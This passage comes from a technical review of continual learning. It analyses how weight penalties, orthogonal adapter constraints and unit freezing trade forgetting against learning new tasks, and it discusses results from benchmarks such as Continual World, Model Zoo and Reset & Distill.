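The two tasks above have different optimal values of θ. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Li, Wu and Braverman, 2023) shows that a penalty can also hurt new learning when the same weights are best for both tasks. In that case, the conflict comes from noise and limited data.

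They study linear regression on two datasets of n examples each. The inputs are fixed, the labels contain noise of variance σ², and the same true weights w* generate both datasets. The learner fits the first dataset by least squares, which gives w₁, and discards the data. It then chooses w₂ to minimise

(1/n)‖y₂ − X₂w‖² + μ‖w − w₁‖²

where μ is the penalty strength. If R₁ and R₂ are the expected errors on the two tasks, the definitions are

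Forgetting = R₁(w₂) − R₁(w₁)

Intransigence = [R₂(w₂) − min R₂] + [R₁(w₁) − min R₁]

The two add up to the total error above the best possible. This intransigence is measured against the best possible weights rather than a separately trained model, and it includes the initial error on task 1.

Li and colleagues also assume that the inputs of both datasets vary along the same set of perpendicular directions, which lets the result split into one piece per direction. Let a be the variance of the first dataset's inputs along a direction, and b that of the second. Where both are positive, the expected forgetting is

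(σ²/n) · b(a − b − 2μ)/(b + μ)²

and the expected excess error on the new task is

(σ²/n) · (b² + μ²b/a)/(b + μ)²

Without a penalty, forgetting is (σ²/n)(a/b − 1), which is large when the old task depends on a direction in which the new inputs hardly vary. Least squares then has almost no information about the weight in that direction, so label noise causes a large error in its estimate. This error barely affects the loss on the new task but greatly increases the loss on the old one. With a = 1 and b = 1/n, forgetting stays close to σ² however many examples there are.

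When only the new task uses a direction, a = 0 and w₁ is zero there. The penalised solution reaches b/(b + μ) of the correct value, which is the single-weight formula when b = 1. A penalty of equal strength on every weight restrains learning in this direction even though the old task does not use it.

A moderate penalty can still reduce forgetting by much more than it increases error on the new task. In one example from Li and colleagues, one direction has a = 1 and b = 1/n, and another, which only the new task uses, has b = n^(−2/3). For n = 1,000 and σ² = 1, the formulas give a forgetting of 0.999 in the first direction without a penalty. A penalty of μ = 0.01 reduces this to 0.008 and adds an error of 0.0025 on the new task in the other direction.

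The penalty can help the continual learner do better on the new task than a separate model. A separate least-squares fit has an expected excess error of σ²/n in each direction it uses. With a = b = μ = 1, the penalised learner's error is half that, because it effectively averages two equally good estimates of the same weight. In a direction that both tasks use, the penalty harms new learning only when b/a exceeds 1 + 2b/μ, meaning that the old data determine the weight much less precisely than the new data do.

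In another example, no setting of μ works. One direction again has a = 1 and b = 1/n, so it needs strong protection. In the other, a = 1/n² and b = 1/n, so the old estimate is almost pure noise and the new task must be free to replace it. Writing x for μn, the sum of forgetting and intransigence is approximately

(1 + x²)/(1 + x)²

for σ² = 1 and large n. It is never below one half, and reaches that value at x = 1, where forgetting and intransigence are each about a quarter. Training on both datasets together would bring the error close to zero.

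Li and colleagues conjecture that a penalty using curvature information, as EWC does, could solve this problem. The formulas for single directions support this conjecture. If the penalty in each direction is proportional to *a*, it is strong in the first direction and negligible in the second, and both errors shrink towards zero as *n* grows. The equal penalty fails here because it protects a worthless estimate as strongly as a good one.

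They also simulated problems with 200 dimensions, averaging 20 runs of each. Every method did well when the tasks were similar. When the tasks were moderately dissimilar, learning without a penalty failed, but a well-tuned penalty reduced error at the same rate as joint training. When the tasks were very dissimilar, even the best μ did much worse than joint training.

The proofs cover only linear models trained on two tasks with a shared optimum, so the numbers don't carry over to neural networks. Two predictions still seem testable. A weak penalty may improve learning on the new task even though a strong one makes it worse, and Fisher weighting should help most where the old data were uninformative. The penalty sweep by Servia-Rodriguez and colleagues fits the first prediction, but the gain under their weakest penalty is only about two validation examples and could easily be chance.

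### What an orthogonality constraint discards

An orthogonality constraint between tasks restricts the new adapter to certain directions but, unlike a penalty on distance, does not limit how large it grows. Liu and colleagues derive how much of an update the constraint excludes.

Let ΔW* be the update that training on task t would produce without the constraint. Let P be the matrix that projects onto all the input directions of the earlier adapters, so that ΔW*P is the part of the update that responds to those directions. With the constraint A_i A_tᵀ = 0,

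ΔW_t P = B_t A_t P = 0

The closest permitted update is ΔW*(I − P), where I is the identity matrix. Its rank is no higher than that of ΔW*, so an adapter of the same size can represent it. The kept and discarded parts are perpendicular, so their squared sizes add up:

‖ΔW*‖² = ‖ΔW*(I − P)‖² + ‖ΔW*P‖²

The discarded share is

ρ_t = ‖ΔW*P‖² / ‖ΔW*‖²

For example, suppose that an earlier adapter responds to the direction (1, 0) and that, without the constraint, the new task's adapter would respond to (0.6, 0.8). The constraint removes the 0.6 component and keeps the 0.8 component, so ρ_t is 0.6² = 0.36.

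This share equals the lost share of the possible improvement only for a linear layer trained with squared error on inputs that vary equally in all directions. If the inputs vary most along the old directions, even a small ρ_t can mean a large loss of improvement. If the inputs along old and new directions are correlated, the permitted part of the update can make up for some of the loss. Update size alone does not determine the drop in immediate accuracy, so a test should compare ρ_t with the measured drop.

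Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues measured an overlap of about 5 percent. For comparison, in a layer with 1,024 inputs, a randomly oriented update would have about 3 percent of its size in the directions of three earlier adapters of rank 10. The measured overlap is small, then, but removing the penalty still improved transfer to the next task.

Liu and colleagues describe the discarded part as reusable knowledge and argue that more of it is lost as tasks become more alike. This claim must be qualified for O-LoRA, which keeps the old adapters active while it trains a new one. The new task already receives the old adapters' outputs, so if these suit it, ΔW* does not have to repeat them. The constraint prevents the model from changing its response to the old input directions. Two similar tasks might require such a change, such as a sentiment task and a topic task that use the same words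 for different labels, but similarity alone does not guarantee that anything useful is lost.

### How fast the directions run out

Exact orthogonality also limits how many adapters a layer can hold. A layer with input width d has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and an adapter of full rank r uses r of them, so at most d/r such adapters fit. With a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8, the limit is 512 adapters.

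The cost starts long before the limit. If each task wants randomly oriented directions, the expected discarded share for task t is

ρ_t = (t − 1)r/d

With the same width and rank, the expected share is 2 percent for the tenth task, 19 percent for the hundredth and 50 percent for the 257th. Doubling the rank doubles it. A soft penalty, such as the one in O-LoRA, has no hard limit because it allows some overlap, but this overlap makes it protect the old tasks less.

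*SeqLoRA* (Parsa, Simsar and colleagues, 2026) applies the strict version to image generation. The method teaches a model one new concept at a time, such as a particular pet or object, and projects each new adapter exactly onto the unused directions. The researchers give a limit of 192 concepts for a width of 768 and a rank of 4, and say that later concepts have to fit into a "shrinking complement".

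They also trained 16 concepts in four random orders, found that order had little effect on the final images, and concluded that the method does not make later concepts systematically worse. But the first 15 concepts had used only 60 of the 768 directions, or 8 percent, so this test could hardly have revealed a shortage. In their longest sequence, of 101 concepts, earlier concepts had used 52 percent of the directions before the last one was trained. Comparing the late concepts in such a run with separately trained adapters would be a much stronger test.

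The random estimate may be wrong for real tasks, because adapters may tend to use the same directions. In *LORASPACE*, Sathiyalogeswaran, De Silva and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in five collections of adapters. They scaled the adapters to equal size, stacked their matrices and counted the directions needed to preserve 99 percent of the total squared size. If the adapters did not overlap, the count would be close to the sum of their ranks.

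| Collection | Adapters | Sum of ranks | Directions needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image adapters, pool A | 11 | 784 | 446 | 57% |
| Image adapters, pool B | 17 | 1,112 | 521 | 47% |
| Image adapters, pool C | 17 | 1,792 | 819 | 46% |
| LoRA-Hub, related language tasks | 48 | 768 | 474 | 62% |
| LoRA-Retriever, varied language tasks | 48 | 384 | 368 | 96% |

In the worst case, adapters do not overlap, and doubling their number doubles the directions needed. Four of the five collections fill the space much more slowly than this. In the image pools, doubling the number of adapters multiplied the directions needed by about 1.35 to 1.46. In the varied language collection, the factor was about 1.92.

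The low image figures don't show that the adapters have much in common. Their summed ranks exceed the layer width in most layers, so some overlap is unavoidable, and each adapter has weak directions that contribute little. In pool C, random adapters with matching strengths would need almost the same number of directions. LoRA-Hub shows the clearest sign of shared structure, since it needs about 30 percent fewer directions than its random counterpart.

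Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues also looked at the full LoRA-Hub collection of 196 adapters, each of rank 16. The summed ranks reach the layer width at 64 adapters. Each new adapter added about 11 directions before that point and only about one after it.

Unconstrained adapters overlap because they reuse directions, which leaves more of the space empty, but an orthogonal method forbids this reuse. With related tasks such as those in LoRA-Hub, an orthogonal learner might have to discard a large part of each update it would otherwise make. With varied tasks, it would discard little at first, but the space would fill almost as fast as the simple count predicts. After 64 adapters of rank 16, an exactly orthogonal method would have no directions left, whereas a method that shares directions could continue.

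These adapters were trained independently, so the measurements show which directions adapters use when trained separately. New adapters trained in sequence, with earlier ones active, might use other directions. Protection also seems to help most where it excludes the most. Parsa and colleagues found that their projection reduced the mixing of visually similar concepts from 0.434 to 0.386 on a similarity score, but made little difference to a diverse group, whose score was already below 0.08.

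### Protecting whole units

A third kind of protection freezes the parts of a network that matter most to old tasks. In *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (September 2026), Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues work out its effect over the whole course of training. They use a "teacher-student" model, in which one fixed network generates the labels and another learns to imitate it.

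The student has K hidden units, and each task's teacher has M. The student learns task 1 with all its weights, then freezes them and learns task 2 through an adapter of rank L. Each task has its own output head. As the number of input dimensions approaches infinity, random fluctuations average out, and a finite set of differential equations gives the exact error on both tasks at every moment.

The equations show that LoRA starts slowly even without added protection, because the adapter begins with no effect and has to align gradually with the new task through a narrow bottleneck. LoRA eventually reaches about the same task 2 error as full fine-tuning, so in a short experiment its slow start could look like an inability to learn.

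To protect task 1, Marchetta and colleagues freeze the κ hidden units with the largest output weights for that task. Training on task 2 can change only the other K − κ units, so its update has an effective rank of at most min(L, K − κ). How much this limits task 2 depends on how far the hidden units have specialised. Early in training, they follow a common average of the teacher's features. Later, individual units match individual features.

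Before specialisation, freezing more units reduced forgetting at little cost to task 2, because a few free units could match the rough solution that the network reached in the time available. With specialised units there was a sharp threshold. The student learned task 2 fully only if

min(L, K − κ) ≥ M

With K = 10 and M = 5, freezing five units leaves five free, which is just enough. Freezing eight leaves only two, and the error on task 2 then stays on a plateau at every adapter rank. Protection that looks harmless in a short run or on an easy task may therefore prevent a model from learning finer distinctions.

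Which units are frozen matters more for the old task than for the new one. In the unspecialised setting, freezing the most important units, the least important units or a random selection gave similar results on task 2. Freezing the most important units caused the least forgetting, while freezing the least important caused more forgetting than ordinary LoRA.

The theory covers only two tasks, but the threshold suggests a limit on longer sequences. If each task needs M new units, which are then frozen, a network of K units has room for K/M tasks. Tasks that can reuse frozen features would need fewer new units.

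Marchetta and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with ResNet-18, an image classifier whose channels play the role of hidden units. Task 1 had 50 classes from the CIFAR-100 dataset, and each later task had 10. After task 1 they froze half of the channels in each layer, and after each later task they froze another 5 percent. Task 2 could therefore change 50 percent of the channels, and task 6 only 30 percent. At that rate, a twelfth task could not change any.

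| Method | Mean immediate accuracy, tasks 2–6 | Mean change on earlier tasks by the end | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.1 | −15.9 | 74.5 |
| Full fine-tuning with frozen channels | 84.9 | −7.2 | 78.3 |
| LoRA | 85.9 | −11.9 | 75.2 |
| LoRA with frozen channels | 84.3 | −6.1 | 78.7 |

Freezing channels lowered full fine-tuning's immediate accuracy by 4.2 points and its forgetting by 8.7 points. For LoRA, the reductions were 1.6 and 5.8 points. The final average rose by more than 3 points in both cases, so protection was worthwhile over six tasks.

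The experiment can't show whether protection harms learning more on later tasks, because the immediate accuracy is averaged over tasks 2 to 6, which could hide a decline as the free channels ran out. The experiment also used only three random seeds and didn't train a separate model for each task. A longer run with accuracy reported for each task could show whether performance falls gradually or drops at a threshold. It should also vary the network's width, since a wider network ought to postpone any decline.

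### Competition within one shared model

Penalties and frozen units deliberately limit what a model can learn. Even without them, a shared model may underperform because no single solution suits all tasks. Ramesh and Chaudhari (2021) analyse this problem in *Model Zoo* for a model trained on several tasks at once.

Let E_1(h) be the excess error of model h on task 1, meaning its error rate minus that of the best model in the class under consideration. Let h_i* be the best model for task i. Ramesh and Chaudhari describe how useful task i is for task 1 with an exponent q_i ≥ 1, defined by

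E_1(h) − E_1(h_i*) ≤ c · E_i(h)^(1/q_i) for every model h

An exponent near 1 means that a model whose error on task i is close to that of the best model, h_i*, also has an error close to that of h_i* on task 1. Larger exponents mean that data from task i are less useful for task 1.

Now train one model, ĥ, on k tasks including task 1, with m examples each. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E_1(ĥ) ≤ (1/k) Σ_i E_1(h_i*) + (c/k) · [ê + c′√((D − log δ)/(km))]^(1/q)

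Here ê is the average training error, D measures the size of the model class, q is the largest of the exponents, and c and c′ are constants. The sum measures conflict between tasks, which is zero when the model trains on task 1 alone and grows when the best models for the other tasks do badly on task 1. The expression in square brackets measures the error from limited data, and it shrinks as other tasks add examples. A larger model class can reduce conflict, but it needs more data.

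The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error. It shows when sharing *may* be worse than training alone, because a weaker guarantee doesn't prove a worse result. A stronger conclusion needs a lower limit. Suppose that for two tasks

E_1(h) + E_2(h) ≥ γ for every model h in the class

Any shared model then has an excess error of at least γ/2 on one of the tasks. A separate model does better on that task if its excess error is below γ/2. The single-weight example has this form, with losses in place of error rates. In that example, γ is 0.25, and λ = 1 leaves an excess loss of 0.125 on each task. With a second weight and a task label, the model could fit both tasks, and γ would be zero. Separate experts can also remove the conflict if the router sends each input to the right expert.

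Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, derives a lower limit on the capacity that many tasks need. Suppose that a shared representation Z can carry at most C bits of information about an input, and that each input has a label Y_t for each of T tasks. Then

Σ_t I(Z; Y_t) ≤ C + TC

where I(Z; Y_t) is the information that Z carries about label t. TC, the total correlation, is the sum of the labels' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, so it measures how much the labels overlap. If the labels are independent, TC is zero, and giving every task b bits requires C ≥ Tb. A 10-bit representation can answer ten independent yes-or-no questions about an image perfectly. With twenty such questions, it can carry on average only half a bit about each, so some answers must be uncertain.

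This limit applies to any training method, sequential or joint, but it assumes that the same input may have to serve every task. If each task has its own recognisable inputs, the representation can use all its bits for the current task. Bits are also hard to count in a real network, and the rank of an adapter does not measure them directly.

Joint training can help distinguish competition between tasks from the effects of protection. If tasks compete for a model that is too small, a model trained on all the data together should also perform worse than separate models, and a larger shared model should narrow the gap. If joint training matches the separate models but the continual learner does not, the tasks are compatible, and the shortfall comes from learning them in sequence or from the protection.

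## Experiments on networks trained from random initialisation

If the calculations are right, penalties that accumulate should slow learning more and more over a sequence of tasks, and methods that freeze weights should learn without this slowdown until few free weights remain. Networks that start from random weights are good for testing these predictions because pretraining hasn't given them most of the features they need. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and use small networks.

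### Twenty robot tasks in a row

The 2021 benchmark of Wołczyk and colleagues contains ten tasks, such as hammering, closing a tap and unplugging a peg. The simulated arm learns them in a fixed order and then repeats the sequence, for a total of 20. The agent consists of two networks, each with four layers of 256 units. The actor chooses movements, and the critic estimates the reward they will bring. Both have a separate output head for each task, so the agent does not need to infer the task.

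Four of the methods, EWC, L2, memory-aware synapses (MAS) and variational continual learning (VCL), penalise changes to the weights. L2, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tried, applies the same penalty to every weight. MAS protects the weights that most affect the network's output, and VCL keeps a probability distribution over the weights and penalises departures from the old one. All four are applied only to the actor, because protecting the critic as well made EWC perform much worse. PackNet freezes some of the actor's weights after each task. A-GEM stores old examples and corrects updates that would increase the loss on them.

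Forward transfer in the table is the learning-curve score described earlier, so zero means the agent did as well over the million steps as a network trained on the task alone. Adding forgetting to final success gives the success rate just after training.

| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Success just after training | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (no protection) | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
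| L2 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| MAS | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 | −0.52 |
| VCL | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.13 |

All four penalties nearly eliminated forgetting, but with each of them the agent learned new tasks worse than a separate network did. Sequential training did not cause this, because fine-tuning, which is also sequential, did better than separate networks. Compared with fine-tuning, EWC lowered forward transfer by 0.37 and L2 by 0.91. The gap remained at the end of training on each task, when EWC was 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning and L2 was 33 points behind.

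Wołczyk and colleagues tuned each penalty for the best final average, so these reductions in learning were measured at only one setting of each. For L2, that setting was the strongest of the eight values they tried, and a weaker penalty would probably have allowed better learning and more forgetting.

The loss in forward transfer also depends on the order of the tasks. EWC's forward transfer was close to zero on the ten tasks in their standard order, without the repeat. It was −0.45 and −0.54 in two other orders, and averaged −0.31 over 20 random orders. The standard order therefore makes EWC look better than it usually would.

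Replay did surprisingly badly. An agent that kept all its past experience and trained on it alongside the new task ended with a success rate of 0.12 and a forward transfer of −1.34. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that the critic is the cause, because in this method it also has to learn the old tasks. If they are right, the result reflects a difficulty of reinforcement learning and is weak evidence about replay in image classification.

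### How PackNet avoids most of the cost

PackNet keeps each task in its own part of a single network. After training on a task, it selects the weights that matter most to that task, 5 percent of the total in this experiment, and removes the rest. It retrains the selected weights for 100,000 steps on experience already collected, then freezes them permanently. For the next task, it can train all the weights that are still free and use the frozen ones without changing them.

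The method makes forgetting impossible by design and takes only 15 percent more time than fine-tuning. But it needs the identity of the current task, and dividing up the weights requires knowing the number of tasks in advance. At 5 percent of the weights per task, 20 tasks use up the whole network. Half of the weights are free when the eleventh task begins, and only 5 percent when the twentieth begins.

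A low score on the first task pulls down PackNet's average forward transfer. Forward transfer on that task should be about zero, because there are no earlier tasks to help or interfere, but PackNet scored −0.49. This is probably because Wołczyk and colleagues had to limit its gradients to a very small size to stop training from breaking down near changes of task. Fine-tuning scored 0.13 on the same task, which suggests that small differences in this measure can arise without any transfer. Excluding the first task, PackNet and fine-tuning both average about 0.21.

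PackNet does not match fine-tuning's forward transfer in every task order. Over 20 random orders of the ten tasks, its forward transfer averaged −0.04, against 0.17 for fine-tuning. Frozen weights can evidently hinder learning even when many free weights remain. PackNet still finished with by far the highest success rate, 0.72 against 0.53 for EWC.

### Slower learning on the second pass

Every method did worse on the second pass, even though an agent should learn a task faster the second time. Fine-tuning's score fell from 0.32 to 0.08, and PackNet's from 0.21 to 0.17. Judging by its scores for individual tasks, EWC fell from about 0.02 to −0.39.

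Fine-tuning does not protect earlier learning, so its decline must have another cause, which probably explains part of EWC's decline too. The gap between EWC and fine-tuning still grew from 0.30 to 0.47, as the single-weight calculation predicts, because this version of EWC adds together the stiffness from all earlier tasks. L2 accumulates stiffness in the same way, but its gap from fine-tuning stayed at about 0.95 because it had learned so little on the first pass that it had less room to decline.

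PackNet's results also fit the idea of a limit on free weights. Its score rose by an average of 0.07 on the first six repeated tasks and fell by an average of 0.32 on the last four. The clearest cases are placing an object on a shelf, where the score dropped from 0.44 to −0.03, and unplugging a peg, where it dropped from 0.80 to 0.46. Fine-tuning barely declined on these two tasks. On a pushing task, however, fine-tuning's score fell even more than PackNet's, so a shortage of weights may not explain the drop there. PackNet shouldn't have needed more weights for any of these tasks, because it had already stored a solution to each.

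Wołczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the general decline. Long training may have reduced the network's plasticity, or the continual set-up may interfere with reinforcement learning, for instance by hindering exploration. At each change of task, the agent discards its stored experience and takes random actions for 10,000 steps. To measure the effect of this, they trained agents on the same task twice in a row. Transfer averaged only 0.38. It rose to 0.58 when the agent kept its stored experience, and to 0.61 when it skipped the random actions.

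The resets therefore make transfer look worse than it could be. They explain the decline less convincingly, because they happen at every change of task on both passes. Loss of plasticity remains possible, but it can't have been severe in the unprotected network. At 0.08, fine-tuning had lost most of its head start but was still learning slightly better than a fresh network.

### Separate image classifiers as a baseline

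Ramesh and Chaudhari made the comparison with separate models central to their 2021 study of image classification. Their theorem on competition between tasks suggested that splitting a network might be better than sharing one, so they included a very simple learner called Isolated. Isolated trains a new network on each task and stores it unchanged. At test time it uses the network trained on that task, so it needs task labels.

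The networks came in two sizes, with 3.6 million and 0.12 million weights per task, and each was trained for up to 200 epochs (passes over the data). Twenty of the small networks have 2.4 million weights in total, not far above the 1.6 million reported for a single network trained with EWC.

The small version beat almost every continual-learning method in the comparison by a wide margin. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, it reached 90.2 percent, while the best earlier method reached 80.0. On miniImageNet, a set of larger photographs also split into 20 tasks, the figures were 82.5 and 64.0. The true advantage of separate training is smaller than these margins, because many of the earlier scores come from other papers and the other methods on miniImageNet trained for only one epoch.

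The comparison is fairer when every learner trains for one epoch. The next table has results for miniImageNet and for a version of CIFAR-100 in which each task is a natural group of classes, such as people or food containers. "New" is the accuracy on each task when the model first learned it, and "final" is the accuracy after all 20 tasks.

| Accuracy in percent, one epoch | CIFAR-100 groups, new | CIFAR-100 groups, final | miniImageNet, new | miniImageNet, final |
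|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 53.3 | 34.5 | 62.4 | 46.7 |
| EWC | 52.2 | 34.7 | 61.3 | 47.9 |
| Experience replay | 54.9 | 41.4 | 64.0 | 55.4 |
| Isolated, small networks | 58.7 | 58.7 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| Isolated, large networks | 41.3 | 41.3 | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Model Zoo, small networks | 59.1 | 60.3 | 66.6 | 81.0 |

Small separate networks scored 4 to 7 points higher than EWC on new tasks. EWC's protection of earlier tasks explains little of this gap, because plain sequential training, which has no such protection, was only about one point ahead of EWC. EWC also protected earlier tasks very little in these experiments, since it forgot almost as much as plain training did.

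Some of the remaining gap may come from the choice of network. One epoch was too short to train the large separate networks, so they did far worse than the small ones and worse than any of the sequential learners. With 200 epochs, the large networks beat the small ones on both datasets. If only the large networks had been tested, and for only one epoch, continual learning would have appeared to beat separate training.

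Separate training also wastes data that tasks could share. Model Zoo, the main method of Ramesh and Chaudhari, adds a small network at each step and trains it on the current task and up to four earlier tasks, favouring those on which the system still makes errors. For each task, it averages the predictions of all the networks trained on that task. With the full training budget and large networks, Model Zoo raised final accuracy from 91.9 to 95.0 percent on the ordinary CIFAR-100 split and from 86.3 to 96.8 percent on miniImageNet.

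In the one-epoch results on miniImageNet, less than one point of the gain came from using old data when the model first learned a task. The other 14 or so points came later, when new networks trained on old tasks again, so most of the benefit went to old tasks. This required storing their data. Averaging many predictions was not enough by itself to produce the gain, since a very large ensemble of separately trained networks reached only 67.3 percent.

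Sharing parameters helps more when data are scarce, so separate networks are a harder baseline to beat when each task has plenty of data. On the ordinary CIFAR-100 split, joint training beat separate networks by 3.5 points with all 500 images per class and by 7.9 points with 100.

### Relearning from scratch and copying the result

In Continual World, earlier tasks usually helped an unprotected agent. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024), in *Reset & Distill*, found sequences in which earlier tasks did serious harm. They used the same family of robot tasks and trained agents for three million steps on each, using either SAC or PPO. In one sequence, the arm was trained to sweep an object into a hole, then to push an object past a wall, and then to close a window. Both algorithms could learn the pushing task from scratch, but both failed completely at it after the sweeping task, even though nothing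 protected the old weights.

The agents then learned to close the window fairly well, which counts against loss of plasticity as the explanation. The usual warning signs were mixed. Many units had become inactive and the network's features had become less varied, which both suggest lost plasticity, but the weights were still changing a great deal and the shape of the loss looked healthy.

Ahn and colleagues tried four remedies for lost plasticity on this sequence. ReDo resets inactive units, InFeR keeps the features varied, CReLU replaces the activation function so that gradients don't vanish, and Wasserstein regularisation keeps the distribution of the weights close to their initial distribution. With each remedy, success on the pushing task stayed far below the level reached by training from scratch. They conclude that the harm depends on which task came before, so general remedies for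 lost plasticity don't remove it.

But dependence on the preceding task can't explain the decline on Continual World's second pass, because nine of the ten tasks follow the same task in both passes.

The Reset & Distill method uses two actors. The online actor and its critic start from new random weights for every task. Once the online actor has learned the task, it generates examples of situations and the actions it would take in them. In the next step, called distillation, a second, permanent actor learns the task by imitating these examples instead of by trial and error, while also rehearsing a small stored set from each old task.

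The experiments compare the method with others on sequences of eight tasks. The easy sequence consists of tasks that don't harm one another. In the hard sequence, six of the seven transitions between tasks were harmful in earlier tests on pairs of tasks. The table gives results for soft actor-critic (SAC). Transfer is the success rate on a task just after learning it, minus the success rate when the task is learned from scratch. ClonEx prevents forgetting by training the agent to imitate its old behaviour on stored examples.

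| Method | Transfer, easy | Transfer, hard | Forgetting, easy | Forgetting, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| EWC | −0.07 | −0.46 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| ClonEx | −0.06 | −0.51 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| ClonEx with CReLU | −0.20 | −0.56 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| ClonEx with InFeR | −0.12 | −0.50 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Reset & Distill | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

ClonEx almost eliminated forgetting and learned new tasks about as well as fine-tuning, so protecting old tasks did little or no additional harm to new learning. Without the fine-tuning row, a reader might have attributed all of the −0.51 to protection. The EWC row provides little evidence about penalties because, at the fixed strength that Ahn and colleagues used, EWC prevented hardly any forgetting.

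Plasticity remedies helped in some cases with PPO. Adding InFeR to ClonEx improved transfer from −0.43 to −0.08 on the easy sequence, but only from −0.61 to −0.46 on the hard one. Some of the negative transfer may therefore be due to a loss of trainability, and most of the rest may be specific to the tasks.

Reset & Distill is bound to score close to zero on transfer because it learns every task from scratch. The more useful finding is that the permanent actor lost at most 4 percentage points when copying the solutions. The method keeps one network of fixed size and matches separate training, but it has to store examples from every task and, as Ahn and colleagues acknowledge, can't produce positive transfer. They also selected tasks that an agent learns almost perfectly from scratch, so their experiments could hardly have shown positive transfer.

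They also tested whether a freshly reset network could safely use old knowledge as an extra input, as in an earlier method called Progress & Compress. On the only sequence tested, which had three tasks, the network again struggled with the pushing task, and only a reset without the old features worked. Resetting the weights is therefore not always enough, because misleading old features can hold back a new network too.

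### Adapting to future tasks from a few examples

In 2026, Inamdar and colleagues applied their few-example test to older methods, including EWC. They trained image classifiers from random weights on sequences of 5 to 20 tasks. After each task, they gave a copy of the network ten training steps to adapt to each of the other tasks.

EWC roughly matched replay and plain sequential training on immediate accuracy, but not always on accuracy on future tasks. With ten examples, EWC adapted well on a sequence of five tasks on digits. On the 20-task sequences, its accuracy on future tasks dropped after the first few tasks and kept falling, while plain training and replay improved slightly.

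Full training probably hides the loss of plasticity. The network had 50 epochs on each task in the CIFAR-100 sequences, which was enough to make up for a poor start, but it could not do so in ten steps. EWC and plain training used the same step size in this test on CIFAR-100, so step size can't explain the difference between them.

A lack of similarity between tasks doesn't explain it either. One sequence uses the same ten digits throughout, rotated a little further in each task. The last tasks closely resemble the first because the rotation has reached almost 360 degrees, and every method except EWC benefited from this resemblance.

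Inamdar and colleagues also measured the rate of adaptation. On one of the 20-task sequences, EWC and plain training scored best among the existing methods, which appears to contradict the results above. However, this measure rescales each network's results so that its own worst performance counts as 0 and its best as 1. A network that climbs from 20 to 40 percent can therefore score the same as one that climbs from 20 to 80 percent, if both make the same share of their progress with each extra example. EWC could thus adapt quickly relative to its own limited range and still reach a low accuracy.

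In the study, EWC fell behind training without a penalty as the sequence of tasks grew. The study did not train a fresh network on each task for comparison, so we can't tell whether EWC ended up worse than learning from scratch. It also tested EWC at only one penalty strength, and performance might have declined less with a weaker penalty.

### When remembering helps new learning

Other work links better memory of earlier tasks with better learning of new ones. *Is Forgetting Less a Good Inductive Bias for Forward Transfer?* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers have measured transfer in a way that builds in a conflict between the two. If a penalty on forgetting is active while the network learns a new task, the transfer score reflects the penalty's restrictions on learning as well as the usefulness of what the network remembers.

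Chen and colleagues tested how well a network's features transfer to a new task without the restrictions normally placed on the network to preserve earlier tasks. After each task, they froze the features and trained a temporary linear classifier on 5 to 100 examples per class from the next task. They then discarded the classifier and resumed continual training. The experiments covered up to 100 tasks and several image datasets. Networks that had forgotten less generally did better on the next task. The same was true when they retrained a copy of the whole network instead of only a classifier.

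This finding is compatible with the results in Continual World. A penalty may preserve features that would help with a new task but stop the network from using them fully. Chen and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off when accuracy is measured after continual training, and they recommend their own measure mainly for models that people will later fine-tune freely. The restricted score is the relevant measure for someone who has to keep the protection switched on.

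In a small experiment, Continual World tests whether the benefit of an earlier task survives training on another task in between. Wołczyk and colleagues built eight sequences of three tasks in which the first task helps with the third much more than the second does. Average transfer was 0.57 when training went straight from the first task to the third. With the second task in between, a method that remembers the first task well should have preserved that benefit, but transfer was 0.40 for fine-tuning, 0.19 for PackNet and 0.08 for EWC. Fine-tuning, which forgot the most, therefore learned the third task best. In some sequences it kept almost all of the benefit, which means that a network can stop performing a task and still hold features from it that speed up later learning.

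The difference in metrics is not a full explanation, because Inamdar and colleagues still found that EWC fell behind when they tested copies of the network outside its normal training. The choice of methods may matter more. Chen and colleagues found the least forgetting with joint training on all tasks so far and with a form of meta-learning, which trains a network to learn quickly. Both methods had access to all the old data. Training on more varied images may have both improved their features and reduced forgetting. Varying the strength of one penalty while keeping the data the same would test the effect of forgetting more directly.

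One result from Chen and colleagues does suggest that memory itself matters for transfer. When they started with a pretrained network, training the output head first and then the rest of the network gave the best transfer, even though the network forgot more of the new tasks than it did under joint training. It had kept more of its accuracy on the original pretraining data, so forgetting on the new tasks was a poor measure of how much it had retained overall.

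Similarity between tasks explains some of the other disagreements. It is probably the main reason fine-tuning gained from earlier tasks in Continual World but lost heavily in the hard sequence of Ahn and colleagues, although the two studies also used different networks, training lengths and measures. Similarity also affects which methods of protecting earlier learning work. Inamdar and colleagues reported that A-GEM adapted best to future tasks when the tasks had little in common, while replay did worse under those conditions. But similarity can't explain the harm from EWC, which appeared on both related robot tasks and rotated digits.

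Sequence length matters particularly for penalties. EWC looked harmless on five digit tasks and on the first pass through ten robot tasks, but fell behind in both studies as the number of tasks approached 20. The comparison across lengths is imperfect because the five digit tasks were also much easier and used a smaller network. Length alone doesn't cause the decline, since replay improved slightly over the same 20 image tasks.

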